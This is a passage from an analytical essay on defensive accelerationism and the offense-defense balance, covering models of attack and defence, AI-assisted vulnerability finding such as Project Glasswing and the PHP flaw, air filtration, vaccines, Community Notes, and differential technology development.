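Even with a good measure, a step towards defence might not always be an improvement. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter an attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies to keep the peace and any war between them is big. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. A technology that helped defence a little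 could therefore leave two rivals worse off by reducing a large attack advantage to a moderate one. The result applies to opponents that arm against each other, so it has little bearing on natural diseases or accidents.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance between attack and defence often changes when both sides double their spending, which a ratio such as 3 to 1 doesn't capture. For example, a wall along half of a border is nearly useless because an invader can go round it, but doubling its length to cover the whole border may make the border very hard to pass.

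They find a similar effect when attackers and defenders search software for unknown flaws. Suppose a program contains 10 flaws and each side finds some of them at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it. If each side finds 1 flaw, the attacker can expect 0.9 useful ones, because there is a one in ten chance that both found the same one. If each finds 5, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds 8, the number falls to 1.6, and if each finds all 10, it is zero. Better search tools on both sides therefore help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that.

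This gives accelerationists a good argument. If a tool is dangerous when mediocre and protective when excellent, a slow transition prolongs the dangerous period. However, the calculation assumes that programmers add no new flaws during the search and that defenders deal with every flaw they find. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to gain a decisive advantage only if defenders can find most flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear. They add that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help the defender.

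More investment does not always favour defence in the end. Suppose each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of destroying the missile it aims at. If 10 interceptors face 10 missiles, about 2 missiles get through, and if 100 face 100, about 20 do. Stopping them all would take so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way. Defence wins at high levels of investment when the defender can cover every route of attack and holds the advantage on each one. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work, so their model does not show that biology meets these conditions.

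### Clancy's model of faster science

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) asks whether speeding up science is good if it also makes engineered viruses possible sooner. In an appendix, he gives a simple model in which faster science favours the protectors, even if it produces many more harmful technologies than safe ones.

The model relies on new technology being expensive at first, so that large organisations get it before small ones. Large organisations have a stock of capabilities, A, which grows at a yearly rate g. Small organisations get the same capabilities T years later, so their stock, a, is A/(1+g)^T. A share s of all capabilities is safe and a share o is offensive. Clancy assumes that large organisations supply the defence and that only small ones attack. The ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities is then sA/(oa) = s(1+g)^T/o.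 When science grows faster, the same delay leaves the attackers further behind.

Clancy then supposes that AI gives small organisations a share x of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. They now have a + x(A − a), and the ratio becomes:

s / (o[(1 − x)/(1 + g)^T + x])

Clancy gives T no value. He does estimate that new technologies have usually followed the scientific discoveries behind them by about 20 years, and that number can serve as an illustration. If safe and offensive capabilities are equally common, the ratios are:

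| Growth of science | No help from AI (x = 0) | AI closes half the gap (x = 0.5) | AI closes the whole gap (x = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.49 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 4% a year | 2.19 | 1.37 | 1.00 |

Faster growth improves the ratio in every column except the last. But g and x may not be independent, because the AI that speeds up research may also help small groups catch up. If science grows at 4 percent and AI closes half the gap, the ratio is 1.37, which is worse for the protectors than 2 percent growth without AI. On this measure, the extra growth no longer helps the protectors once AI closes about 40 percent of the gap.

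The ratio also depends on the length of the delay. With a delay of 5 years instead of 20, it is only 1.10 at 2 percent growth, even without help from AI. Delays in AI itself can be short. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that training an image classifier to a fixed standard cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They add that the same improvements let the biggest spenders train better models, so the leaders usually stay ahead. This supports Clancy's picture of a moving gap, but it doesn't support his assumption that the gap is 20 years long.

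The most important assumption is that large organisations are the protectors. Clancy defends it by pointing out that most people do not want to cause mass death, so anyone who does will find it hard to recruit experts or raise money, whereas a vaccine company can advertise for staff. At its peak, the American atomic bomb project employed about one in a thousand American workers, and only states have ever built such a weapon.

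But the bomb is also a counterexample, since a government built it and dropped it on cities. If large organisations attack too, both sides have the full stock A and the ratio is s/o, however fast science grows. Buterin sees this danger in central control, and his preference for decentralisation also fits the model badly. In the model, spreading technology more widely raises x, which is a loss, and a household that buys an air filter adds nothing to the defence. The model therefore supports acceleration by trusted institutions more than defensive accelerationism.

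Clancy also counts capabilities without weighting them by importance. With 100 capabilities at the start, half of them offensive, small organisations have about 74 offensive capabilities after 40 years without help from AI if science grows at 2 percent, and about 110 if it grows at 4 percent. Faster growth improves the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities, but it also gives attackers more weapons. If even one of those weapons is what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin, the ratio is the wrong measure. A government can also have a defence without using it, for example by leaving vaccines in a warehouse.

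Clancy does not rely much on the argument. He estimated that a year's worth of better science might cut the annual danger by about 0.26 percent, found that this hardly changed his overall results, and moved the discussion to the appendix.

### Hard cases

Technologies that can both protect and harm are called dual-use, and some are much easier to classify than others. They are why the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Clancy quotes, doubted in 1955 that anyone could "separate the lions from the lambs" in technology. He expected any division into useful and harmful subjects to break down within a decade.

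The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses vulnerability finders, programs that search software for flaws, as an example of defensive work that may also help attackers. Once both sides have the same finder, whoever acts on its results first wins. A browser company can send a fix to its users quickly, while a hospital may have to keep an old system running for years. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which concerns organisations that adopt defences late, notes that software already contains more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit. If so, AI could help attackers exploit more of these flaws without discovering new ones.

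Checking the results is also a burden. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes language models that write plausible but false security reports in seconds, which human experts then spend hours or days reviewing. However, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports contests in which AI agents attacked and defended live systems, and neither side had a statistically significant advantage when the defenders had to keep their services running as well as keep intruders out. Both sides in those contests faced the same constraints, whereas a hospital and its attackers do not. A vulnerability finder is probably defensive if the software is updated quickly, and offensive otherwise.

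A vaccine platform is a method, such as mRNA, that can produce vaccines against many diseases with small changes. It is easier to classify than a vulnerability finder because a vaccine does not infect anyone, so a lone attacker gains little from having one. A state might gain more, since it could vaccinate its own soldiers before releasing a disease. The research behind the platform is less clearly defensive because some of it could help people design a virus. Clancy observes that most small groups that tried to make their own Covid vaccines included expert scientists, used older methods or got weaker results. For now, vaccine platforms mainly strengthen large institutions, and their value to everyone else depends on whether those institutions share the vaccines in time.

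Mass surveillance is hard to classify for a different reason. It can expose someone who is planning an attack, but Buterin points out that a government can also use it to let a protest go ahead, identify the people who took part and quietly punish them later. Asking what happens once everyone has the technology does not help much here, because a state with millions of cameras has powers that a citizen with one camera does not. Apple, Google and Microsoft know far more about Nielsen than the East German secret police knew about its citizens, and he is puzzled that they do not behave much worse. Something other than the technology must be restraining them. Monitoring waste water for viruses is much safer, because it can warn a city of an outbreak without tracking any individual.

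Surveillance also shows that calling a technology "defensive" involves an unstated judgement about who deserves protection. *Beyond Defensive Technology* argues that defensive technologies are those that preserve the existing state of affairs, whether or not it is good. For example, if a dictator uses an AI model to censor the internet, research that makes models harder to trick into breaking their rules also makes the censorship harder to evade. This is a strong objection to treating defence as good in itself. People have to decide who the protectors are before they can measure what helps them, and they may also disagree about this on a farm, where a disease sensor may protect the animals or only the owner's income.

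Open-weight AI models have many uses, and the problems of each use apply to them. In Clancy's terms, releasing one raises x for both small defenders and small attackers. Whether a model is defensive depends on the task, since the same model could help a volunteer secure a program and help a terrorist with virology. Pilz and colleagues emphasise that a release is irreversible, whereas a company that offers a model through its own servers can still change the rules or withdraw it.

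Indoor air filtering is the clearest case of a defensive technology on this list. A filter removes both natural and engineered germs, so nobody has to identify the attacker or wait for a cure. It protects visitors as well as the person who paid for it, and gives attackers almost nothing they could use against a building that also has filters. Filters could still make people feel safe enough to take more risks. *Beyond Defensive Technology* suggests that a country with better bunkers might be more willing to start a war, and an attacker with good filters might be less afraid of its own weapon. But if most buildings had filters, the attacker's victims would be safer too, although an attacker could still choose a disease that spreads by food or touch.

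### When to spread a technology and when to restrict it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a proposal for national security policy, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer a rule for such cases. People should spread a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence, and should not spread it if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. The rule therefore does not forbid spreading a tool that makes petty fraud a little easier, even if it favours attackers.

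They argue that AI often favours attackers in biology and in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. A cure takes a long time to find, and a pathogen copies itself and may do most of its damage first. Many viruses still have no cure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

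Infrastructure suffers from what Hendrycks and colleagues call "patch lag". Operators may leave software unrepaired for years or decades because they cannot interrupt the service, the company that wrote the software has closed, or other equipment works only with the old version. An attacker then needs only one flaw that the operator has missed. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast this with the Chrome browser, which receives frequent updates and is more resilient. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American attempt during the Cold War to build a shield against nuclear missiles. It failed despite heavy spending, as one would expect from Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile example.

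These arguments give good reason to expect attackers to do well against today's defences, but they do not show that the advantage is permanent. The argument about biology mainly concerns cures, and air filters can be installed before a cure exists. Patch lag comes from the way operators buy and run their systems, so money and regulation could reduce it. An advocate of defensive accelerationism can accept most of what Hendrycks and colleagues say about the present and use it to decide what to build.

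Their objection about timing is harder to answer. If it takes fifteen years to fit filters and replace old control systems, a model that helps people make weapons next year will arrive in a world that favours attack. Restricting the model in the meantime would fit the aim of protecting people, but it would be hard to reconcile with Buterin's distrust of central power. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track advanced AI chips and help keep the most dangerous models from terrorists.

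The rule is also difficult to apply to a general-purpose model, which may favour defence in one field and attack in another. Restricting the whole model because of its worst use would take useful tools from defenders, but releasing it because most uses are harmless would make the worst use available to everyone. There is a good case for waiting when people are unsure, because they can release a model later but cannot take it back.

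Pilz and colleagues suggest that companies with the most advanced models use the delay before weaker developers catch up to build defences, for example by finding software flaws before others can exploit them. This should work best where defenders can install repairs quickly. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biotechnology, attackers may have such a large advantage that even a better model would not be enough to stop them.

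## Whether speeding up defence has worked: cyber, biological and information defence

In January 2025, Buterin wrote that work on defensive technologies was "bearing fruit", citing progress on open-source vaccines, growing recognition of the value of healthy indoor air, and a breakout year for prediction markets. These are signs of activity and interest, but they don't establish whether fewer people fell ill, lost data or believed something false. The answer to that differs by field.

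The most direct test has been in computer security. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic let defenders use a powerful model to repair their software before attackers had anything similar, roughly as Pilz and colleagues had suggested.

### Early access for defenders

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. About 50 organisations that build or maintain important software received access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The model was good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many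 as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

These numbers come from the company that sells the model, and they measure flaws found rather than attacks prevented. The Mozilla result is the most persuasive because Mozilla also fixed the flaws it found. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Work on those flaws slowed sharply after the search.

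| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | High or critical flaws |
|---|---|
| The model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real and as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The stages are not strict subsets of one another, because some maintainers asked for reports straight away, without an outside check. Even so, the table shows that the delay was in the work people had to do on each flaw: reproducing it, judging how serious it was, writing a report, and designing a repair that didn't break anything else. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had too little capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

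The 75 patches are an early count. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days that Anthropic normally gives them before it publishes a flaw, and some repair flaws without announcing it. Companies that owned their code moved much faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product used a less capable public model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They could change their own software without first persuading an overworked outside maintainer to do it.

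Slow repair also undermines an argument for better tools for finding flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which such tools eventually favour the defender, assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find. In their example of a program with 10 flaws, if each side finds 8 at random and the defender repairs all 8, the attacker can expect 1.6 useful flaws. If the defender repairs only 4 in time, the attacker can expect 4.8. When defenders repair half or less of what they find, better tools on both sides keep helping the attacker until both sides have found every flaw.

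Project Glasswing also fits poorly with the decentralised part of Buterin's strategy, because a single company decided who would get the model. In June it added about 150 organisations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), but a small hospital or a volunteer outside the programme still had to wait for others to supply fixes. Anthropic said it restricted access because no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model. The early results therefore support giving defenders a head start, but they are not evidence that open access would have produced the same benefit.

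### A weakness caught before anyone relied on it

Defenders largely avoid the repair problem when they find a flaw before deployment. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving that a message or website is genuine, and was designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency, NIST, and had survived two years of expert review.

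A researcher at Anthropic who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography then set Claude Mythos Preview to work on it. The model read the published research, ran mathematical experiments and found a better attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, for the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work needed to recover a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but users would have to double the key size to regain the intended security.

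Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme from the competition. One of them, Léo Ducas, says people could still use HAWK safely but that it would no longer be efficient enough to compete. Nobody had to install an update, because no production system used HAWK.

How much the AI added is less certain. Daan van Gent, who had worked on attacks against HAWK, thinks only one modest step was missing. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also reports that a human reached similar results later the same week, so the model may have brought the discovery forward by only days. It could contribute more by reviewing schemes that few experts have time to study, since a $100,000 review is cheap compared with replacing a standard that billions of devices already use.

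AI speeds up defence most when answers are easy to check and the design can still change. In a second project, the model took about a week to improve an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct. Researchers could test the HAWK attack by running it, but the attack on weakened AES required far too much computation to run in full.

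### When the software is already in use

Defenders faced a much harder task in October 2026 because of a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by about 70 percent of websites. Researchers had noticed several bugs in PHP in 2024 but found no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. A team at the security company Calif later used AI to show that attackers could exploit them (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*).

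The team privately told PHP's maintainers, who released a fix on 21 October. Jacobson (2026) wrote in *How an OpenAI model exposed a flaw* that governments and organisations around the world then rushed to install the fix. According to Whittaker, a wave of mass attacks was largely averted. This is probably the best example so far of AI helping to protect a large part of the internet, although the same AI assistance turned harmless-looking bugs into dangerous ones.

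Important software can also have very few staff. The PHP project has only one full-time employee, and many services run old versions that no longer receive support, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. The owners of those services may have to upgrade before they can get the repair, and using AI to find more flaws would not help them do that.

Hurried patching can also disrupt systems. In November 2026 a series of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the US National Security Agency (NSA). Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, report that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. The link to hurried patching is clearest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,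 said that after the PHP alert some patched systems did "not come back up" as expected, including at the NSA. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause.

The official's explanation of the outage illustrates a problem that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had described in September, though one case doesn't prove that AI-driven patching is making the internet unstable. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds and loses little when it fails. A defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent and a good one may give no clear sign that it has worked. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon concluded that defenders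 "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

Waiting to install a security patch is also dangerous, because its release leaves anyone without it more exposed than before. Grantham-Philips and colleagues note that Google has found attackers using language models to study patches and work out which flaws they repair. Defenders have to choose between installing a patch quickly, with little testing, and leaving open a flaw that attackers now know about.

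### Attackers did not need new flaws

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. Security professionals originally built such tools to test their own defences. The tools search exhaustively, learn from failure immediately and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that this may change.

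In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), De Gregorio had already argued that people who download a model can remove its safety training far more cheaply than they could train their own. The NCSC's account fits that argument, but it doesn't separate the attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so it can't show how many attacks a ban on open models would have prevented.

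The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The protections that would have helped, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login, have existed for years. A forgotten digital key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. This limits what a programme like Project Glasswing can achieve, because finding unknown flaws in a browser doesn't protect a company that has left a password exposed.

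Three weeks before the November report, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. The two findings are compatible, because software makers were repairing new flaws at record speed while attackers were making more use of old ones.

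Nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded without those repairs, so it would be wrong to conclude that early access failed. The pressure on defenders is unlikely to ease. On 1 December the NCSC warned of a further step up in AI's offensive abilities, after two models solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. The agency now wants organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Exposing less equipment helps protect against flaws that nobody has found yet.

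### Cleaner air, early warning and vaccines

Air filters favour defence, but their effectiveness has to be tested separately. Andrew Conway Morris and colleagues (2022) tested portable machines that filter air and treat it with ultraviolet light on a Covid ward at Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge. They detected the virus in the air on all five days of sampling before turning the machines on, on none of the five days while the machines ran, and on four of the five days after turning them off. This is good evidence that the machines cleaned the air, but the researchers did not measure whether fewer people caught Covid.

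Far-ultraviolet light could clean the air of a whole room while people are in it. It has a shorter wavelength than the ultraviolet light in older germicidal lamps, and it barely penetrates the living layers of the skin and eyes. In *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber*, Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) released bacteria continuously into a chamber whose ventilation replaced the air three times an hour. Five lamps reduced the bacteria in the air by 98.4 percent. Achieving the same reduction with ventilation alone would have taken about 184 more air changes an hour.

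A result like that does not guarantee fewer infections. Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put conventional germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes and switched the homes between treatment and control periods. They found no significant difference in the rate of respiratory infections in their main comparison. In a second analysis, which followed infections week by week, they found about 12 percent fewer with the lamps. Residents could still infect one another in bedrooms, or catch an illness from a carer at close range, where cleaning the room's air helps less.

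This matters for Buterin's calculation about stopping an epidemic, in which he guessed that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4. If it cut transmission by only 12 percent, his combined factor of 18 would fall to about 5, which would still end outbreaks of many diseases, but not of measles. The care-home trial tests his figure only indirectly, because the lamps covered only some rooms and he imagines clean air nearly everywhere. But it does show that the figure needs evidence from real buildings as well as test chambers.

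Wastewater monitoring has a better record as an early warning. Smruthi Karthikeyan and colleagues (2022) sequenced virus fragments from sewage in San Diego and detected new Covid variants up to 14 days before tests on patients did. Two weeks is a long lead when cases double every few days. But the warning only protects people if the city also has tests, masks or vaccines in stock, and officials who are willing to act before the hospitals fill up.

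The strongest evidence for biological defence comes from vaccines. Researchers published the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in early December. Fernando Polack and colleagues (2020) had tested it in a trial of about 43,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. There were 8 cases of Covid in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group, an efficacy of 95 percent.

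Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) later estimated that Covid vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in their first year of use, based on officially reported Covid deaths, or 19.8 million when deaths missing from official records were included. They also estimated that the vaccines would have prevented about 45 percent more deaths in low-income countries if distribution had been fast enough for every country to meet the international target of vaccinating 20 percent of its people by the end of 2021. These estimates depend on a model of what would have happened without vaccines, but the benefit would still be large after any plausible correction.

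Speeding up vaccines saved millions of lives, but large companies, governments and regulators were mostly responsible for the speed, and patents and export limits affected who received doses. Buterin's hope that ordinary medical facilities might make vaccines from open instructions remains mostly untested.

AI might help attackers by giving untrained people dangerous laboratory skills before defences are ready. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. About 5 percent of the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the group without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual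 tasks. For example, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

The trial suggests that practical skill was still a barrier in the summer of 2025. It is only weak evidence that AI gives no help, because few people in either group finished the core tasks, so only a very large effect would have been detectable. The models tested are also well over a year old, and newer ones are far more capable. For Buterin's strategy, the result suggests that defenders had some time, but it does not show how much is left.

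### Corrections and forecasts

The corrections that Community Notes displays on X are usually accurate. Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of 205 notes about Covid vaccines and found about 97 percent entirely accurate. The system can therefore produce reliable corrections on a divisive subject without an official deciding what is true.

The notes also reduce sharing. In *Community Notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Isaac Slaughter and colleagues (2025) followed about 40,000 posts for which users had proposed notes, and compared those that received a visible note with similar posts that did not. Reposts fell by nearly half after a note became visible, but by only a little over a tenth over a post's whole life, because most of the sharing had happened before the note appeared.

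The delay comes partly from the feature that Buterin admires, since agreement between opposing camps takes time to form and often never forms at all. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, a research group, examined 1.76 million notes in 2025 and found that more than 90 percent had never reached the public. Some of those notes were surely wrong or pointless, so not all of them were missed corrections. But Yuwei Chuai and colleagues (2024) found no clear fall in engagement with misleading posts across the platform when X introduced the system, and suggested that notes came too late to affect the early stage, when posts spread most.

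A lower threshold for agreement would make notes appear sooner and more often, but it would also let one political camp correct the other more easily. AI could remove one source of delay by writing notes within minutes of a post, but people would still have to rate them, much as software maintainers have to check the flaws that an AI reports.

Prediction markets have grown quickly, but their record is mixed. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang (2025) studied more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 US elections. Prices pointed to the right outcome in 93 percent of the markets on PredictIt, 78 percent on Kalshi and 67 percent on Polymarket. These percentages aren't a fair ranking because the exchanges offered different questions, some harder than others. They still count against the idea that more money automatically makes prices more accurate, since PredictIt was much smaller than Polymarket and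 limited how much each person could bet.

A good forecast also doesn't protect people by itself. They can use it to judge how likely an epidemic or a change of government is, but not whether a video is fake, and those who fall for scams are unlikely to check a forecast first. The evidence for Community Notes is better because researchers have measured how people's behaviour changes when a correction appears beside the false claim.

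### From invention to use

In all three fields, defenders often had a working tool before they had a way to get it to the people who needed it. In cybersecurity, software maintainers lack time, and companies fear that a patch will interrupt their business. In biological defence, building owners pay for clean air while visitors get much of the benefit, and poor countries waited for vaccines because richer ones had bought them first. In information defence, a correct note is delayed until people with opposing views agree on it.

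Funding inventors would solve few of these problems. The staff of a project like PHP need salaries, old control systems need replacing, and care homes need someone to pay for and maintain their filters. Governments could set standards for indoor air as they do for drinking water, or make the owners of insecure equipment liable for the damage it causes. These measures fit Buterin's aim of protecting people, but they rely more on public budgets and regulators than on the technologists drawn to his idea.

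Sometimes the obstacle is unfinished research rather than adoption. Far-ultraviolet light still needs large trials that count infections, and Chismon considers making autonomous cyber defence safe an unsolved research problem. Faster science could make a real difference in both cases. A company that has left an old password exposed has an adoption problem, because the technology to prevent this has long existed.

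## How it differs from differential technology development

One of the meanings Buterin gave to the "d" was "differential", after the older principle of differential technology development. That principle means changing the order in which technologies arrive, so that the ones that reduce risk come before the ones that increase it. Nielsen read Buterin's first essay as an account of what it would involve to take the principle seriously. Followers of either idea would fund better vaccines, but they are more likely to disagree about what to do with a dangerous technology while the protection against it is unfinished.

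### Bostrom's principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technology development in *Existential Risks* (2002), a study of disasters that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. He began by arguing that even if a technology is banned, someone will probably build it if it could make a lot of money and needs neither rare materials nor large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, because each breach does little harm, but useless for destructive nanobots, tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild, because a single breach could be fatal.

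People still have some influence over how fast each technology develops, and perhaps over "the sequence in which feasible technologies are developed and implemented". Bostrom therefore wanted them to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

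Some of Bostrom's other advice would not fit in Buterin's essays. He listed surveillance among the technologies to pursue "as vigorously as possible", because it makes rules easier to enforce. He thought that a development that helps attack and defence equally is still useful if a responsible country makes it, since it keeps that country ahead of its enemies. He also thought that states might have to use force against a state that refused controls on a technology that could destroy the biosphere, even before it had attacked anyone.

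Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early, because it could help people deal with other dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would now count work on superintelligence as risk-reducing. He wonders whether such judgements just reflect what people fear at the time, since in 2002 nanotechnology worried more people than AI did.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separated "state risks", which build up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable situation, from "step risks", which come with a single transition. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, used the distinction to work out when to delay superintelligence. He guessed that each extra year of AI safety research would lower the risk of the transition by about one percentage point. Natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes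 add only about 0.0001 points a year, so if they were the only other threat, a year's delay would remove about 10,000 times as much risk as it added. If man-made dangers such as engineered pandemics added more than one point a year, and a safe superintelligence could remove them, it would be better to hurry. AI has changed a great deal since 2022, but the calculation shows that two people can accept Bostrom's principle of differential technology development and reach opposite conclusions about how fast to develop AI.

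### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into advice for research funders and regulators. Their model is climate policy, in which governments promoted low-emission technologies to limit the harm from fossil fuels. They sort the technologies that reduce risk into three groups:

- *Safety technologies* change the risky technology itself. Carbon capture, for example, reduces the emissions of a coal power station.
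- *Defensive technologies* reduce the harm without changing the risky technology. A vaccine protects people from a virus without altering the laboratory methods that someone used to make it.
- *Substitute technologies* provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal.

"Defensive" has a narrower meaning here than it does for Buterin, who would also count many safety technologies as defence. The line between defensive and safety technologies is not sharp. Anders Sandberg, one of the five co-authors, classes seat belts and airbags as defensive in his chapter *Differential Technology Development* because they leave the basic car unchanged, although a carmaker might reasonably call them part of the car.

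The distinction is still useful because different people have to act in each case. Potential victims can often adopt a defensive technology on their own, and customers can switch to a substitute. A safety technology requires the cooperation of whoever runs the dangerous technology. Sandberg's example is permissive action links, electronic locks that the United States introduced in the 1960s to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The armed forces resented the locks, took many years to install them properly, and may have set some of the codes to all zeros.

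### Delay, control and the meaning of risk

Sandbrink and colleagues included delaying or halting risky technologies in differential technology development from the start. Buterin wrote in 2023 that slowing even a single sector is risky, because sectors depend so much on one another. His later support for liability and a soft pause brought him closer to their position, but he still treats slowing down as an exception for the most advanced AI.

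The history of bans offers some support to each side. Sandberg reviewed attempts to restrict technologies and found none that was completely effective. American export controls on strong encryption largely failed in the 1990s because anyone could copy the code across a border. Restrictions on nuclear weapons have worked better because making the weapons takes rare materials and large facilities. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used in battle, though few states badly wanted them. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when the technology needs large and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when a single authority makes the decision.

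Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of imperfect bans. He compares them to the locks on his house, which would not stop a determined burglar but still leave him better off. He adds that opponents of nuclear power probably stopped or delayed some types of reactor without a ban, by making them too expensive to develop.

Sandberg has a better argument for concentrating on the technologies worth speeding up. It draws on what he and Bostrom call the unilateralist's curse, in which one person's mistake is enough to defeat a restriction. If ten laboratories each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous experiment is safe, and they decide independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. The same arithmetic helps protective projects, because one perceptive person is enough to start them. If ten funders, also deciding independently, each have only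 a 10 percent chance of recognising a good vaccine project, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one pays for it.

This fits Buterin's preference for having many independent people choose what to build. One route open to them is the "def/acc" programme that 80,000 Hours advertised with his interview, which paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in their company. Sandbrink and colleagues mainly address government research funders and regulators, but also philanthropists and companies. The difference is one of emphasis, since Buterin also values treaties and public research money.

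The disagreement about decentralisation goes deeper. A follower of Bostrom would judge spreading power by whether it reduces or increases risk, whereas Buterin sees it as part of the goal. The difference is clearest on surveillance. Bostrom recognised the danger that worries Buterin, and listed a repressive world government among the existential risks in 2002. But he judged that surveillance would reduce risk overall, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Buterin fears that a government that combined surveillance with AI could stay "locked in" forever.

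They also differ over which harms matter. Bostrom was concerned with existential disasters, and Sandbrink and colleagues consider any specific risk that a change of timing might reduce. Buterin's idea of attack includes scams and online lies, so a method that protected users from fraud would be central to his programme but hardly feature in Bostrom's. Sandbrink and colleagues also claim less for their approach, offering it as one way to generate options for governments to consider alongside others. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps the advice to "delay or halt" risky technologies.

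### A new way to make genes

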